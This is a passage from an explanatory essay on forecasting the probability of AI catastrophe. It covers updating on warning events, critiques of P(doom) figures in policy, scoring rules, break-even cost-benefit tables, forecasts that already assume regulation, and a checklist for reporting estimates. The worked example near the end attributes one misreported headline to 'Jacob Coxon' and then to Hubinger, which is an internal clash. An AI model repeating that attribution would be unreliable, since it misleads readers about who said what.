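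If 2030 passes without the event, she should become less worried, because the pessimistic view is right in four of the 76 worlds without it, or about 5%. Someone who raises their estimate after every warning sign but never lowers it when an expected sign doesn't appear will end up too pessimistic.

The 25% is her probability that AI is hard to control, and she needs another step to get from that to the probability of catastrophe. If she gives catastrophe a 60% chance when control is hard and 2% when it isn't, her overall probability of catastrophe rises from about 8% to 16.5%.

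Most arguments about a piece of news are about the likelihood ratio. A sceptic who also starts at 10% may think such incidents are almost as common when AI is easy to control as when it is hard, because developers test their systems harshly and report what they find. With a ratio of 1.2, he moves only to 12%. To show where they differ, both people should write down the two probabilities in the ratio before the event, since people easily believe afterwards that they expected it all along.

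Related warnings also share causes. Three independent events, each with a ratio of 3, would raise her probability from 10% to 75%, but three incidents involving the same faulty security system are closer to one event. The tournament's AI results could mislead a reader in the same way. The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four results, so the real ratio is probably much closer to 4 than to 65. Even that ratio would only be evidence that the experts are better at forecasting AI's abilities.

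## How to use the estimates in a decision

The forecaster whose probability of catastrophe rose from 8% to 16.5% after a warning event still has to decide what to do. If she advises a government, some people would tell her to leave the number out of her advice. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this in 2024, in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, on the grounds that probabilities of extinction from AI are guesses that look like measurements. They republished the essay in October 2026 because they thought such numbers were influencing policy more than ever and were no more rigorous than before.

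Narayanan and Kapoor judge a forecast by whether the forecaster could convince a sceptic. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence before acting on it. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a forecast: past cases, a model of how the thing works, or trust in the forecaster's judgement. They argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

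### No past cases and no tested model

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have proposed using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether developers will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

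The blogger Scott Alexander also thinks reference classes can't settle the matter. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he counts about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. He also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier one and, he says, wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. The economist Tyler Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology and that people should go ahead with it. Alexander replied that if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, there would be no past cases either, and nobody would find that reassuring.

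He is right that ignorance isn't evidence of safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it is. They want governments to act on the risk, but they also write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on their site, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if the future is so hard to forecast, and the essay contains no good answer.

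A reliable model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how frequency falls as size increases. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Counting deaths from small AI accidents and extending the trend would fail, as titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. There have been too few deaths to establish a trend, and the result would describe current AI, not the future systems that people worry about.

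Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a tested model. Carlsmith's six steps organise a person's judgements but don't replace them. This is compatible with the position in Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, an essay on international politics, which accepts percentages as long as everyone understands that they express confidence, unlike lottery odds.

### Forecasters whom nobody can check

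Without past cases or a model, people have to rely on the forecaster's judgement, and forecasters disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Their accuracy on short-run questions hasn't shown whom to believe, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic track record could show this for very small probabilities.

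Two hypothetical forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% even to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. She is clearly the worse forecaster. But if the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, very few events are that unlikely, and her exaggeration barely affects her Brier score. It would take about a trillion questions to show reliably that she is worse using that score, or about a hundred million using the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

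The argument is sound for disputes between 1% and one in a million, but it applies much less to larger estimates. A forecaster who keeps giving 20% to events that really have a 2% chance will expect ten of them to happen in 50 questions and see about one. It is still hard to find 50 questions similar enough to extinction for the result to be informative.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score encourages forecasters to exaggerate small risks, since a forecaster who says 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. This argument is unconvincing for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast.

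Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that numbers are still worth using because vague words hide disagreement, as happened with the Bay of Pigs report. He adds that giving a percentage doesn't imply any particular amount of knowledge. Someone could give a 50% chance of heads both for a coin they know is fair and for one they suspect is biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an estimate can ask.

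Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that unique events can have probabilities. They worry more about what happens when officials hear the estimates. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that about a thousand times too high for the label, and they take the story as evidence that numbers are a poor way to communicate risk. But if Khan had said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have learned how worried she was. Narayanan and Kapoor also needed a number to explain how they would use the word, since their objection implies a threshold of about 0.015%.

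### The duty to justify a costly policy

The most persuasive argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is that a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify, it would owe an explanation to the people and companies that lost out, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% would be a weak explanation. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and leave aside whether the estimates might be too low.

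The usual reply is that everyone who makes a decision acts on a probability, whether or not they state it. In the podcast debate *14-Year-Old Forecaster Challenges My P(Doom)*, Shapira tells his guest that people can't opt out of reasoning this way. A government that rejects a restriction acts as if the risk were too small, or the restriction too ineffective, to justify the drawbacks.

That is correct as arithmetic, but Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a jury that acquits someone is refusing to punish him without adequate proof, not claiming that he is probably innocent. The comparison also shows that the disagreement is really about which mistake is worse. Courts demand so much proof because most people think convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Someone who thinks wrongly permitting dangerous AI is far worse than wrongly delaying safe AI will want the burden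 of proof to be lighter, or to fall on the developers.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander agreed, but asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. They should, because a reporting rule that is sensible if the risk is 0.01% could be far too weak if the risk is 20%.

The essay also warns about multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss. If extinction counts as the loss of everyone who might ever live, even a tiny risk outweighs every other concern. Shulman and Thornley share this worry in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They say democratic governments can't use an argument that would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. But they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special concern for the distant future, already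 supports spending more to prevent catastrophes.

### What the forecast is for

Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using extinction probabilities in public policy. They don't mind academics studying them or companies using them privately. They also support other quantitative forecasts about AI. In the preface that Normal Tech added in October 2026, they say Narayanan advises FRI's LEAP panel and considers it extremely valuable.

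Narayanan and Kapoor want such forecasts to be about something meaningful. More than 1,300 people on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but pointed out that the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and performance on those exams doesn't show whether AI will replace workers.

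Harford asked what P(doom) forecasts are meant to achieve. He described planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully predicted world demand for computing power but didn't consider whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Their forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but it was of little use. An accurate P(doom) could be just as unhelpful to a minister who has to choose between guarding laboratories, power grids and AI companies' computers.

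Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends studying the routes by which AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe. It criticises a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, even though such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. Deaths on that scale are a good reason not to plan around extinction alone. But a minister with a limited budget would still have to judge how likely each route is, so she would need several probabilities instead of one.

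### When the figure changes the choice

US regulators have compared the costs and benefits of their rules for decades, although nobody can reliably quantify some of the benefits. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) describes one way to handle this, break-even analysis, with an example adapted from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The analyst calculates how large the unknown quantity would have to be to justify a rule's cost, then judges whether it is likely to be that large. The unknown quantity can also be the probability of a catastrophe.

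To do this for AI, an analyst needs a value for the lives at stake. According to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Suppose a measure would cut the risk that AI kills everyone by a tenth. The benefit per person is the risk × 0.1 × $10 million, and the last three columns show whether that exceeds three possible costs per person:

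| Risk without the measure | Benefit per person | Worth $500? | Worth $5,000? | Worth $50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 | Yes | No | No |
| 2% | $20,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20% | $200,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At $5,000 per person, or about $1.7 trillion for the United States, the choice flips at

5,000 ÷ (0.1 × 10,000,000) = 0.5%.

Advisers who put the risk at 2% and 20% can therefore stop arguing about it, because both should support the measure. Advisers who put it at 0.3% and 0.7% are much closer together but should make opposite choices. At $500 the break-even point is 0.05%, and every estimate in the table is high enough to justify the measure. At $50,000 it is 5%, so an adviser who says 2% should oppose the measure and one who says 20% should support it.

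A commenter on Richard Hanania's newsletter wrote that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. That is true for cheap measures and many expensive ones, but the difference probably matters for something as costly as halting AI development for decades.

The assumption that the measure removes a tenth of the risk is a guess. If the $5,000 measure removes only a hundredth, its break-even point rises from 0.5% to 5%. If it increases the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do, no estimate can justify it, and a higher estimate strengthens the case against it. Much of their dispute with people who want restrictions is therefore about what restrictions would do, which a more accurate estimate of P(doom) wouldn't settle.

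The calculation is better for finding the break-even point than for setting a budget. It leaves out the harm from takeovers that people survive and the benefits of AI that a measure might delay. At a 20% risk, it also gives the measure a value of $200,000 per person, which is more than most people could pay.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* suggests that a 1% risk over two decades could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it. It compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. But 5% a year for twenty years adds up to about a year's GDP, so on this simple reckoning the spending would have to remove most of the 1% risk to be worth it. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* is more explicit about this condition, finding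 that even the tournament's low forecasts imply quite high spending if there are cost-effective ways to reduce the risk.

### Forecasts that already assume regulation

Break-even analysis requires an estimate of the risk without the measure, but many published estimates, including Christiano's from 2023, already account for measures the forecaster expects. As another reader of Hanania's newsletter pointed out, the fact that forecasters aren't very worried therefore doesn't show that regulation is unnecessary, because they may be predicting that regulation will prevent the disaster.

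Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that governments will regulate AI strongly. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% if they do and 20% if they don't. Her overall estimate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

A minister who reads an overall estimate of "about 3%" and abandons regulation as unnecessary will face a risk of 20%. If the regulation causes the difference, it lowers the risk by 19 percentage points, more than six times the overall estimate. The opposite mistake is to cite a high estimate as proof that nothing can be done, when that estimate assumes governments will do nothing.

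One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but that would be a terrible reason to cancel the deflection programme. For asteroids and climate change, analysts can describe a world in which nobody tries to reduce the risk. The reader thought this was hopeless for AI, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them, and concluded that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless.

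A forecaster can judge a particular bill without imagining a world without any safety work. She can estimate the risk if the bill passes and the risk if it fails, accounting in each case for how she expects companies and other governments to react. As with the question about a pause, she should assume that whether the bill passes has nothing to do with new evidence of danger.

### How to report an estimate

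Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and advise policymakers to ignore surveys that present only combined numbers. They also cite work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser on why two identical probabilities can justify different decisions. One may have better evidence behind it, leave less room for reasonable disagreement, or be less likely to change when new information arrives.

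A usable report therefore needs more than an outcome and a percentage. The table lists seven things to include, with each applied to the statement Chen misreported in the headline "10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon".

| What to report | How to state it | Hubinger's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The exact event | AI kills all humans |
| Deadline | A calendar date | September 2036 |
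| Assumptions about institutions | Whether the figure allows for new laws and for developers adopting safer methods | Not stated |
| Range | The lowest and highest plausible values or, for a group, the middle half of the answers | Above 10%, with no upper limit |
| Method | A direct judgement, a calculation or a survey, with the exact question | A personal judgement, without a calculation |
| Respondents | Who answered, how the organisers chose them and how many declined | One person, who leads alignment science at Anthropic |
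| What would change it | An event that people could observe, and the new estimate if it happened | Not stated |

A headline has room for the speaker, the number, the outcome and the deadline:

> Anthropic researcher sees more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone by September 2036

The opening paragraph can supply the rest, including what is missing:

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, posted the estimate on X as his own opinion. He gave no upper limit or calculation, and didn't say whether he was allowing for new regulation or what would change his mind.
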